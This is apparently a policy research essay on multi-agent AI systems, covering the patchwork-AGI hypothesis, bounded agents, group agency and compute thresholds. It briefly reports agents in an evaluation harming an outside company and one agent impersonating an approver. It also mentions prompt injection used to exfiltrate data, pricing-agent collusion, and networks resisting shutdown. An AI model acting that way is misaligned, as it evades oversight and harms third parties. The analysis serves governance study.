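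When testing a team of agents on work tasks, the tester should also run a single agent on the same tasks and score both on success and conduct, as Shen and colleagues did. Without this comparison, a team that gets better results by dropping a rule just looks better. Each arrangement needs several runs, because the same population can settle on different conventions in different runs.

Testing a group of agents can itself do harm. The Hugging Face incident happened during an evaluation, in an environment that OpenAI had built to isolate each agent, and it damaged a company that had no part in the test. Testing a large group of capable agents for misbehaviour requires stronger containment than testing one agent, along with active monitoring and someone able to stop the test.

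Testers cannot assemble some groups of agents. A retailer can test its pricing agent against copies of itself or against invented rivals, but it does not have its competitors' agents or know their instructions. Since small changes in a prompt can affect how high prices go, an agent could pass these tests and still collude with its real rivals.

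## The argument that general intelligence could emerge from a network

A network of agents with many owners is the hardest kind of group to test, because nobody can assemble it in a laboratory. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin, Jacobs, Krier and Osindero, of Google DeepMind, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear in such a network. By AGI they mean a general-purpose system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Under the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, a network could reach that level even if no single agent in it did. Most safety research instead assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test and correct it before release.

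According to Tomašev and colleagues, no existing model comes close to having all the abilities that AGI requires, even models trained with far more than the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A patchwork AGI could therefore consist entirely of frontier models, and the hypothesis does not imply that models below the threshold would be enough.

### The premises

The argument starts from the uneven abilities of current AI. Models can reason at doctoral level about hard problems yet make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Tomašev and colleagues write that most models cannot reliably complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. That figure is out of date for the strongest models, since METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. The tools, instructions and control software around a model, known as its scaffolding,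 add to the unevenness. Scaffolding written for one kind of work can make an agent worse at other kinds, so two agents running on the same model may have different skills.

Pooling different skills is worthwhile only if they complement one another. The routing calculation in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* suggests that the gain from pooling frontier models may be small. But that calculation leaves out access to private data and special tools, which may differ more between agents than the quality of their models does.

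Cost also gives businesses a reason to use many agents. A frontier model costs more than most tasks justify, so companies often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this demand to produce countless specialists, and they argue that a specialist may still cost slightly less even if frontier models become much cheaper. This explains why a network of specialists might exist, but not why it would be more capable than a frontier model, because a specialist that does a generalist's job for less money adds no new ability.

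Specialists can combine their skills only if they can find one another and exchange work, which shared protocols let them do. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to outside data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different makers communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents.

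A common protocol lowers the cost of hiring another model. Suppose a frontier model would do a job for 50 cents and a specialist for 5. Hiring the specialist pays only if finding it, briefing it and checking its work cost less than 45 cents. If a protocol cuts that cost from 60 cents to 10, the hire becomes worthwhile, along with many others like it. Tomašev and colleagues expect a network's density, and so its intelligence, to depend on such costs. Past technologies such as electricity spread slowly because companies had to reorganise first, and the same need would delay a patchwork AGI. But if the costs fall close to zero, the agent economy could grow faster than people build safeguards for it.

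Their example of pooled skills is a group of agents that can produce a financial analysis report, which none of them could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to find trends in the figures, and Agent A combines the results into a summary.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that financial research suits groups unusually well. The example also starts with an orchestrator that can already divide up a financial report. A generally intelligent network would have to divide up tasks that nobody had planned for, and planning was the weak point in the experiments with small models. The premises make it plausible that networks will accumulate many skills, but general intelligence also requires a planner that can apply those skills to unfamiliar tasks.

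Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to coordinate better than people do. Agents exchange information quickly, copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims, and a coordinating agent can deal with every member without layers of managers. They suggest that collective intelligence may therefore grow with the number of agents and the density of their interactions, given enough compute. Measurements so far are less encouraging, because coordination overhead rose faster than group size and copies of one model also share blind spots.

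Other researchers go further and consider collective intelligence the more likely route to general intelligence. *Holos* (2026), a design for a web-scale system of language-model agents, treats AGI as a large-scale property of an "intelligent ecosystem" and aims to build the infrastructure for it. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the idea of a single, titanic artificial mind is almost certainly wrong, because human intelligence is itself collective. They report that reasoning models do better on hard problems because their written reasoning resembles a conversation among several points of view.

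That finding also supports the sceptic's case, because a model that can carry on the whole conversation by itself has less need of a network. Hyland and colleagues, who favour systems of many agents, concede that a single model can be more efficient because it keeps the entire discussion in one place and avoids the overhead of passing messages.

### How the transition could happen

Tomašev and colleagues describe a gradual route and a sudden one. Skills could accumulate gradually as more agents join the network. The sudden change could come when a person, or possibly an automated process, introduces an orchestrator that is better at dividing tasks and matching them with agents and tools, so that skills already in the network become usable together. They also think a network might manage without an orchestrator if agents can look one another up in directories and borrow or buy the skills they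 lack.

The sudden route is a bigger problem for a training-compute threshold, because the network would improve without anyone training a large new model. In *AOrchestra*, fine-tuning the small orchestrator brought a modest gain of this kind with very little training compute, though this was far from a jump to general intelligence.

The network may also include people. In the first version of *Distributional AGI Safety*, from December 2025, human workers might supply what agents lack, such as legal standing, established trust or a physical body, perhaps without knowing what the wider project was. A later revision addresses the objection that adding people makes the hypothesis trivial, since people already have general intelligence. Under the revision, a mixed network still counts, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work while people do only narrow or physical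 tasks.

The transition could also go unnoticed. A developer can run a standard set of tests on a single model before release, but a network has no release date, and each owner sees only their own agents. If capability grows continuously, there may be no distinct moment when the transition happens. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks that no single member could solve, across enough fields to count as general.

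Someone would probably notice some of the signs, because customers would know that agents were doing work for them that no agent could do before. But they might not notice how far those abilities extended in total. This can happen even inside one company. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI staff saw early signs without recognising what they meant together.

### Drexler's services

The idea that general capability could come from many limited systems is older than today's agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls it "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, such as translating a document. Drexler assumes that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research, so AI will speed up its own development and developing new services will itself become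 a service. The whole collection can then do whatever people ask without any single system being generally capable, because people can commission a new service for any task that the existing ones do not cover.

He gives translation as an example of great ability confined to a narrow purpose. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but its job would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. Developers who optimised it for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge towards translating.

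Drexler agrees with Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind that general capability need not reside in one agent, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Drexler concludes that people have little reason to build a self-improving general agent, because services would provide the same benefits with less risk. He thinks the question of what advanced AI systems might choose to do is relatively tractable and focuses on what people might choose to do with them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the network supplying the services may itself become the dangerous system, and that making each agent safe separately would not address this danger.

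In Drexler's model, developers make each service for a purpose, test it before release and keep it stable while people use it, whereas the DeepMind team worries most about a network that nobody set out to build. Drexler's services may also be superhuman at their individual tasks, so his model gives no reason to think that weak components would be enough.

### The case for deliberately limited agents

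Hyland and colleagues adopt Drexler's modular approach, but their modules are agents, which can plan and respond to incentives. They call an agent bounded relative to a set of goals if a limit on its information, design, resources or permitted actions prevents it from achieving them all perfectly or without cost. A calculator, for example, is nearly perfect at arithmetic but bounded at proving theorems.

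The effect of a limit depends on which resource it restricts. A chess program that looks up positions in a stored table improves with more memory but not with more computing time, whereas one that searches ahead benefits from the extra time. A cap on computing time would therefore restrain only the second program.

They define a bounded multi-agent system as one whose designers have deliberately limited the scope of each component and built the interfaces between components to make the most of this modularity. Each agent has a clear scope that covers what it can observe, infer and do, and what it is trying to achieve. Records at the interfaces let people check that it stays within that scope.

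Hyland and colleagues give the example of a company assistant. An agent that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages outside the company is dangerous because a malicious web page could instruct it to send the data out. Using separate agents for each job, with a controlled channel between them, would prevent this.

Hyland and colleagues base their safety argument on a comparison between the abilities a system has and those its task requires. A single general model has all of its abilities available for every task, including some that only a harmful use would need. A system of specialists can include just the abilities the task requires. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the failure to one component and repair that component without rebuilding the rest. They also point out that people have long experience of governing markets and organisations but very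 little of steering large, opaque models.

They admit that the picture is simplified. It assumes that danger comes from too much of one ability, but several limited abilities might be dangerous in combination. This is the main worry about composite systems, and the proposal does not remove it, because a designer has to know which combinations are dangerous before separating them.

Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that the orchestrator is another weakness, since an unrestricted one would bring back the single powerful model. The sudden route to patchwork AGI depends on roughly this kind of orchestrator, which can find the right agent for any task. A network that followed their advice would give up some of that generality, and its operator would lose business to less cautious competitors if customers wanted the general version.

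### Does a network have goals, or only capabilities?

If a network has capabilities but no goals of its own, the danger comes mainly from the people who give it tasks, so its operator or a regulator could reduce the risk by controlling access. But a network with its own goals might resist attempts to stop it, no matter who its customers were.

Tomašev and colleagues expect some agents to form groups resembling companies, which may have motives distinct from those of their members. Other agents may only trade with one another, as people do in a market. Drexler argues that a system of intelligent agents need not pursue any one objective, and he attributes the assumption that it must to idealised models of human decision-makers. But he accepts that organisations can be drawn towards goals such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources, and says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like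 behaviour need further study.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose that a group counts as one agent if treating it as a single, goal-directed decision-maker correctly predicts what it does, including after someone changes its circumstances. This test does not require looking inside the group. Any behaviour fits an agent that is indifferent between outcomes, so they call agency non-trivial only when the supposed agent behaves differently in at least two situations.

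A common design in machine learning shows how two programs can together have a goal that neither has alone. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward that each action would bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the actor chooses headlines and the reward is the number of clicks. The critic's score depends only on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's score depends only on the critic's prediction. The pair still chooses the headlines that bring the most clicks.

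Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a single-decision version, that the pair can validly be described as one agent maximising the reward. This explains why the pair has an incentive to change the world in ways that raise the reward, for example by making readers angrier, even though the usual analysis finds no such incentive in either program.

They also prove that some groups cannot be goal-directed in this sense. A group is not a non-trivial agent if each component's policy stays fixed when the rest of the system changes and the group-level description keeps all the information the group acts on. A stable translation service comes close to having such a fixed policy. The service that develops new services does not, because its purpose is to change how other services work. The agents that Hyland and colleagues want to use do not have fixed policies either, because they respond to incentives.

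Group agency can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each decide how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent whose preferences have the same mathematical form as a citizen's. For comparison, they calculated the error from assuming that pollution would not change.

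| How each country decides | Error, country as one agent | Error, assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves vote | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves vote charges citizens for the losses their votes cause others, which gives them a reason to state their preferences honestly. A median vote adopts the middle proposal. Under both rules, a country behaved much like a single agent. When one randomly chosen citizen decided, treating the country as a single agent gave worse predictions than assuming no change at all, partly because nobody can predict a random choice.

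Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation, whose citizens are equations, as a proof of concept, but it suggests that a network's goals depend on both its members and the rules for combining their decisions. A marketplace that only matches buyers with sellers may be easier to predict from its customers' orders than from any goal of its own. A network whose orchestrator assigns all the work towards one objective would be much more likely to pass the test.

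### When nobody designed the whole

Limits on individual agents do not necessarily limit a network. In the company assistant, a designer controls the channels between three agents, which separately read private data, read the web and send messages. On an open network, three owners might each give their agent just one of these abilities and consider it safe. If the agents can message one another freely, the network has the dangerous combination of all three, even though no owner broke a rule. Hyland and colleagues rely on barriers between agents for safety, but the protocols that make a patchwork AGI possible are designed to make it easy for agents to connect.

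Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless agree with part of the case for modularity. They write that a multi-agent system may prove "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because overseers could regulate visible interactions instead of trying to align an opaque mind. This advantage depends on someone designing the agents' market and enforcing its rules, so a network that grew without design or enforcement would lack it.

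The Hugging Face incident is a partial test of how well people can oversee agents by reading their messages. The messages helped investigators reconstruct what happened, but the analysis was expensive even though a single company held all the records. On an open network, many owners would hold the records, and some would have reasons not to share them.

Hyland and colleagues also want the agent that proposes an action to be separate from whoever approves it. The incident shows that this protection fails if an agent can impersonate the approver, as one did on the agents' message board.

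Having many owners may provide some protection even if no one designs it. Drexler expects competing systems to check one another and thinks collusion is fragile. The evidence on whether pricing agents collude is mixed, and having many owners would protect less if most of them used copies of the same model.

The law may push operators towards modular systems whether or not those systems are safer. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on broad, general-purpose models, which Hyland and colleagues count as an advantage because it may encourage developers to build safer specialised systems. But an operator who joined specialised systems together without any of the recommended limits would also face lighter duties.

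### Evidence that would favour each side

The patchwork hypothesis would gain support if open networks began to complete tasks in many unrelated fields that the best single model could not complete on the same budget, and if they kept that lead after stronger models were released. If each new model erased the lead, as Noam Brown's remarks about OpenAI's mathematical agents suggest may happen, AGI would more likely arrive in a single model first. The sudden route would gain support if a network's abilities jumped soon after new orchestration software appeared, while the underlying models stayed the same.

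Researchers could test whether a network had goals by blocking its usual way of reaching some outcome and watching what it did. If the agents found another way to the same outcome, although none of their owners had asked for it, a single group-level goal would be the better explanation. If the work stopped until a customer placed a new order, the network would probably have capabilities but no goals.

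A fair test of the bounded design would give the same work to a bounded system and a single general model of similar competence, let attackers try to misuse both, and count the harmful actions. Hyland and colleagues argue for their position without running such a test. The nearest evidence is from Shen and colleagues, who found that agents with narrow roles seldom raised ethical concerns. Those agents kept all the abilities of a frontier model, however, and nobody had designed the interfaces between them for safety. The result still shows a drawback of narrow roles that a bounded system would have to make up for, perhaps by assigning one agent to review the whole project.

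## How to count the compute of a whole system

The third premise in the argument about composite systems is that nobody counts the compute of the whole. Anyone who wanted to count it would first have to choose among at least three totals:

- Summed training compute adds up the training runs of all the distinct models in the system.
- Inference compute can be counted for one task or over a period such as a month.
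- The instance count is the number of copies running at the same moment.

### Two worked cases

Suppose an operator has ten different models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, 10% below the European threshold of 10^25. Their summed training compute is 9 × 10^25, nine times that threshold and 10% below the American one of 10^26. If the operator instead runs a thousand copies of one of these models, the sum is only 9 × 10^24.

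Inference compute depends on the size of the models. If each model has 70 billion parameters and is dense, it uses all of them for every token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model writes a token, so a token takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to adjust the weights. Training such a model on about 21 trillion tokens would therefore take 9 × 10^24 operations.

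A thousand agents that each write 50 tokens a second for 30 days produce about 130 billion tokens. Their inference compute is

1,000 agents × 50 tokens per second × 2,592,000 seconds × 1.4 × 10^11 operations = 1.8 × 10^22 operations.

That is about 1/550 of 10^25 operations, the European threshold for training one model. The agents would have to work for about 45 years to use that many.

This figure leaves out the tokens that the agents read. Processing an input token takes about as much compute as generating an output token, and agents often read far more than they write because each step begins with a record of the earlier ones. If each agent read ten tokens for every token it wrote, the total would be about 2 × 10^23, still 50 times below 10^25. Caching, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read, would lower that total.

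The table compares four systems built from these models, counting output tokens only.

| System | Summed training compute | Inference compute in 30 days | Instance count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of one model | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1 |
| A thousand copies of one model | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1,000 |
| Ten models, one copy of each | 9 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 10 |
| Ten models, a hundred copies of each | 9 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 1,000 |

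A regulator who looked only at training compute would pick out the ten single copies and miss the thousand clones, which do a hundred times as much work, while one who looked only at inference compute would pick out the clones and miss the single copies.

The thousand agents also need little hardware. Each agent, writing 50 tokens a second, uses 7 × 10^12 operations a second, about 2% of what an A100 chip can do at full speed, so the thousand would need about 22 chips running at full speed. In practice the operator would need several times as many, because chips that run language models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations implies a cost of about $13,000 for the month, or several times that with the waiting included.

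### What each total misses

Adding up the training compute of different models overstates what they can do together, because they share many of their errors. Nobody has shown that ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations each can match one model trained with 9 × 10^25.

The sum also ignores how much work each model does. If small models carried out a frontier model's plan, the sum would include all of the frontier model's training compute. If the operator copied the same plan from a file instead, the system would perform just as well, but the sum would be much smaller.

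It is also hard to say which models are distinct. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to make a model more capable than its training run would suggest, including fine-tuning. It reports that fine-tuning begins to improve general performance measurably, by about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original run, and it recommends counting fine-tuning that uses more than 15%. By that rule, ten versions of one model, each fine-tuned with 1% of the original compute, would count as a single model.

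In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can give comparable ability with up to ten times less compute. The small model's compute total leaves out the larger model's training, and a developer could keep the larger model private and release only the small one. They suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 in Europe. Each of the ten models in the worked case would then exceed the threshold on its own if its developer had distilled it from a larger model.

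A system's total inference compute depends on how much compute each task gets and how many tasks the system runs. A thousand agents working on one problem and a thousand agents serving separate customers can use the same amount of compute in a month, but only the first group might solve something that a single agent could not. Compute per task is therefore a better guide to how hard a problem the system can solve, while compute per month is a better guide to how much work it can do. An operator who rents commercial models cannot calculate either figure in operations, because their owners do not publish the models' sizes.

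Counting instances has a similar weakness. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, treats the number of copies a developer can run as a key quantity for governance, because it determines how much work a new model can do as soon as it is ready. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. If each copy then uses a hundred times as much compute per task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, which Ord notes could mean fewer copies or slower ones. A count of instances is therefore of little use to a regulator who doesn't know how much compute each one uses.

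### How inference can substitute for training

Pistillo and Villalobos give two examples of how making many attempts at a problem can compensate for a smaller training run. On a mathematics benchmark, taking ten times as many samples helped as much as using five times as much training compute. On a coding benchmark, increasing inference compute a thousandfold helped more than increasing training compute a hundredfold. Since copies of a model can produce the samples in parallel, these are also measurements of a simple composite system.

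Ord turns such findings into a rule of thumb, which he expresses in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

Under Ord's rule, ten times as much inference compute is worth about five times as much compute in pre-training, the main training run, since 10^0.7 is about 5. A model trained with 10^24 operations would need about 27 times its usual inference compute to match one trained with 10^25. In Ord's example, the same model uses 10,000 times its usual inference compute, which is four orders of magnitude more. Each order of magnitude adds 0.7 to the exponent, so the result is 10^(24 + 2.8) = 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27.

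The rate of 0.7 is uncertain and lies within a range of 0.5 to 1 from studies published in 2021 and 2023, before developers released reasoning models. At a rate of 0.5, Ord's example would match a model trained with 10^26 operations, and at a rate of 1 it would match one trained with 10^28. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference save about two orders of magnitude of training, after which most abilities stop improving. In mathematics and coding, five to six extra orders of magnitude of inference save three to four of training. These figures fit Ord's rate but do not confirm it independently, because both papers rely on a 2023 study that Villalobos co-wrote.

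The rule is unreliable for large groups. It would equate a thousand copies of the 9 × 10^24 model working on one problem with a model trained with about 10^27 operations, but the experiments on groups don't support a jump of that size. Ord warns that many methods of using extra inference compute reach a point where adding more doesn't improve results. He adds that developers are getting past these limits, citing OpenAI's o3, a frontier reasoning model when OpenAI announced it, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the small model o1-mini.

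The gain also depends on the task. Ord expects extra inference compute to help most where people need methodical reasoning or a lot of time, and where solutions can be checked objectively. Finding a software flaw meets all these conditions, while writing a persuasive message meets few.

Ord expects the first threat to thresholds to come from someone who uses perhaps 100,000 times the normal compute on a few important tasks. Doing this for every task would be prohibitively expensive, and he thinks the cost could even make open models less dangerous, because whoever downloads one must pay for the inference. That cost would deter a criminal who wants to attack a million people more than one who needs a single flaw in widely used software.

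### Proposals to include inference in the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos see this substitution as a legal loophole, since a developer could shift compute from training to inference and stay below the threshold with an equally capable model. They propose converting the excess inference compute into training compute and adding it to the model's total.

Measuring the excess requires a baseline. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so training compute grows with the square of a model's size, while compute per token grows in proportion to its size. A model trained with a hundred times more compute therefore uses only about ten times as much per token. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, Pistillo and Villalobos put the baseline at about 10^11 operations per token.

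In their example, a developer raises inference compute for this model from 10^11 to 10^15 operations. They treat the increase as three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and count it as equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. The model's adjusted total is then 10^26 operations, well above the European threshold.

The baseline is a problem because 10^11 operations is roughly the compute needed for one token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^14, so under a literal reading of the rule, nearly every conversation with this model would exceed the threshold. A regulator would have to define the baseline for a typical answer and decide what counts as a typical answer for an agent that works for days. For a group of agents, the regulator would also need to know which of them worked on the same task.

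Pistillo and Villalobos argue that heavy inference makes every use of a model more expensive, so developers may have little reason to exploit the loophole. They also note that if extra inference can save three or four orders of magnitude of training compute in mathematics and coding, regulators would have to watch very small models. By the end of 2024, hundreds of models had used more than 10^23 operations in training, and even more had used over 10^22.

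Ord's more basic objection is that thresholds work by identifying dangerous objects, and a threshold that included inference would have to identify dangerous uses, which is harder. One remedy he suggests is to keep the threshold of 10^26 operations and add a second at perhaps 10^24. The lower threshold would apply only to models whose developers had trained them further to make good use of heavy inference. A regulator could check both conditions without watching anyone use the model, although Ord concedes that the rule would be more complicated and its boundaries less clear.

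A second threshold would cover many reasoning models, but it would have two gaps for composite systems. First, an operator can add inference compute to a model that never had this further training, as Meyerson and colleagues did when they had GPT-4.1 mini vote on a million moves. Second, some useful components would fall below 10^24 operations. The Qwen model in the Orchard experiment is probably one of them, because its main training run would have taken about 3 × 10^23 operations if Alibaba used as much text as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K2.

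### The case against an inference threshold

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, gives four reasons for rejecting inference compute as the basis for regulating advanced agents. Osogami adds that the effective amount of inference is hard to measure in operations because the number needed varies so much between models.

Scaling laws for inference are much weaker than those for training. Researchers have studied only a few ways of using extra compute at inference, and the gain depends on the task's difficulty and on the model. A regulator therefore cannot tell what level of ability a given limit would prevent. The estimates for Ord's example, for instance, span a factor of a hundred.

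Separate parties can also run the same agent in parallel without knowing about one another. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of completing its task by some catastrophic shortcut. If a hundred parties each run the agent once, the chance that at least one run takes the shortcut is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, though none of them has used much compute. This objection is strong for networks with many owners but much weaker for a composite system with one operator, who can add up all the runs.

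A third difficulty is that one agent can store results that another uses later, so it is unclear where one run of inference ends. In the Hugging Face incident, agents on the message board benefited from compute that other agents had used, and a separate total for each agent would not have shown this benefit. A stored result may also be much older than the system that uses it, and its user may not know how much compute produced it.

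Finally, inference and training are hard to separate in agents that keep learning. Ord describes an early example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Pairs of copies played 25,000 games, calling the model thousands of times to search through possible moves. Developers then trained the model to predict the results of that search, so that it played better without searching, and repeated the cycle. The compute used for search became part of the model's training. Rules that define training compute, such as the EU's, must specify whether it includes compute used in this way.

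Osogami proposes instead to limit how many actions agents may take without human approval, and to raise the limit only after shorter sequences of actions have proved safe. For a group of agents, the limit would apply to the whole network of connected actions. Regulators would not have to convert tokens into operations, but they would still have to decide which agents belong together. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

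### Campaigns that need very little compute

Some harms require little compute of any kind, although the arguments about substitution assume that a dangerous system needs a lot. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, estimates what it would take to repeat several real or typical campaigns with open models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. The campaigns include political posts by automated accounts, fraudulent emails to a company's staff, phone calls in a cloned voice, and fake nude images for blackmail.

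Puri models the posting campaign on automated accounts that published about 65,000 tweets about Brexit, and assumes 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 30-billion-parameter model would use about 6 × 10^17 operations to write 100,000 posts of 100 tokens. One A100 at full speed could do that in about half an hour, and one instance of the model writing 50 tokens a second would finish in under three days. The largest email campaign, with 25,000 messages of 500 tokens, would take about 7.5 × 10^17 operations. Puri raises all the upper estimates tenfold to allow for longer reasoning and background research. Even then, each campaign would use less than a millionth of 10^25 operations.

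A system that talks to a victim in a cloned voice can combine three small models. One turns the victim's speech into text, another writes a reply and the third speaks it in the cloned voice. The system has to reply within a second or two, so speed matters more than total compute. Puri finds that ten V100s, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, would provide more compute than the upper estimates for every campaign, and that a buyer could get them second-hand for a few thousand dollars.

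Puri calculated these figures but did not run the campaigns. The email estimate assumes that the attacker already controls staff accounts, and getting that control may be the hardest part of the fraud. Puri also concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough, but one study Puri cites found that open models with as few as seven billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

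Regulators could not solve this by lowering the threshold. Puri argues that ordinary commercial and scientific work uses more compute than any of the campaigns, but the paper's figures only partly support this. Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre takes 10^13 to 10^14 operations, less than the roughly 10^16 needed for the smallest posting campaign. But training a typical recommendation system takes 10^18 to 10^19, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would still affect many legitimate businesses, which supports Puri's conclusion. Regulators also could not use any of the three totals to tell whether a system was being used for blackmail or advertising.

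### What cloud providers can measure

For systems that run on commercial services, the premise that nobody counts the compute is partly wrong. Providers already count tokens because they charge for them. Ansari reviewed four services, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and rated how close various ways of overseeing inference are to practical use. Several kinds of measurement already exist:

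- Every response comes with a record of how many tokens the model read and wrote.
- Separate counts show how many tokens the model used for reasoning and how many came from a cache.
- Account records and logs link each request to a customer.
- Regional settings and logs show where a provider received and routed a request, though not which chips processed it.

A provider knows the size of its own models, so it could convert these token counts into operations and report a customer's monthly inference compute. It could also estimate the number of instances from the request rate. Anthropic's highest published tier allows each organisation 4,000 requests a minute. A thousand agents each sending more than four requests a minute would exceed that limit, and their operator would have to ask for a higher one or use more accounts.

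Other measurements are further from being available. No provider in the review reports how much electricity each request uses. In models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, the pattern of activation could reveal what kind of work a customer is doing. Providers do not release this data, and Ansari expects it to be two or three years before they do. A token count cannot show whether a thousand agents are working on the same problem or on a thousand different ones.

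Ansari's ratings cover whether the technology is for sale and assume that whoever runs the service cooperates. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings and agreed exactly on five. The ratings do not show that a regulator could rely on the records as evidence.

An operator can avoid much of this metering by spreading the work. If the ten models in the worked case came from ten companies, each would see a tenth of the system and none would see the whole. Ansari also points to networks such as Petals, which split a single request among computers in different places. The combined compute of many small deployments might rival that of a large one without any of them attracting attention. (Distributed training, in which many clusters train one model, is a different problem, because it still produces a single model with one training total.)

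A fixed limit on inference would also weaken over time. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and the cost of getting that ability through inference is falling even faster. At a threefold rate, a workload that just reaches the limit today would need only about a twenty-seventh as much compute in three years.

Privacy limits what providers may report, because inference records, unlike records of a developer's training project, concern what individual people ask. Ansari compares checking every query to monitoring communications, and says it is unresolved whether privacy law would allow reporting detailed enough for effective enforcement. Providers also delete records. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. A request may also cross jurisdictions,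 if a customer in one country uses a provider based in another whose data centre is in a third.

Metering fails most completely when operators run the models themselves. Ansari tested the 20 mechanisms against a state that hosts its own inference and found none adequate and 17 inadequate. A private operator can do the same with an open model and far fewer resources than a state. Once someone runs downloaded weights on a local machine, no provider can count the tokens, identify the user or cut off access, and Ansari sees no remedy except controls on the chips. The company that downloads Qwen-2.5 72B to search for security holes would be in this position if it owned its hardware. If it rented chips, the cloud provider could still see how many it used and for how long.

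*The Closing Window* suggests that if dangerous amounts of inference require a lot of compute, they may be possible only on large clusters, which its proposed monitoring regime would already cover. Whether this holds depends heavily on the cluster size at which monitoring begins, as the worked case shows. Using 10^25 operations in a month would take at least 12,000 A100s, which would be hard to hide. The thousand agents would need at least 22 A100s and perhaps a hundred or so, which a medium-sized company could keep in its own building.

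## How current laws treat a system built from smaller models

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as the models inside them, and one system can contain many models. This partly contradicts the last premise in the argument about composite systems, that no law applies to the whole system. But the Act's extra duties for models trained with large amounts of compute apply to each model separately, as do the duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws.

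*AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, summarises the EU law as regulating systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A composite system falls under both sets of rules, but no rule adds up the capabilities of its models.

### What the European threshold covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The European Commission enforces the rules for these models, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets those rules. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

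As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, must document the model, give builders of AI systems the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models can skip some of the documentation.

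Nearly every language model in the systems described so far took more than 10^23 operations to train, so European law covers these parts of a composite system. It exempts models with narrow abilities. A model that can only transcribe speech or only read text aloud is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. In the cloned-voice fraud that Puri describes, only one of the three models, the one that writes the replies, would count as general-purpose.

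The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as carrying systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has reached or will reach the threshold. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence such as benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

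The threshold is less exact than it looks because a provider's compute estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%. If Alibaba reported Epoch AI's figure of 7.9 × 10^24 for Qwen-2.5 72B, the true number could be as high as 1.03 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

### Merging two models or orchestrating them

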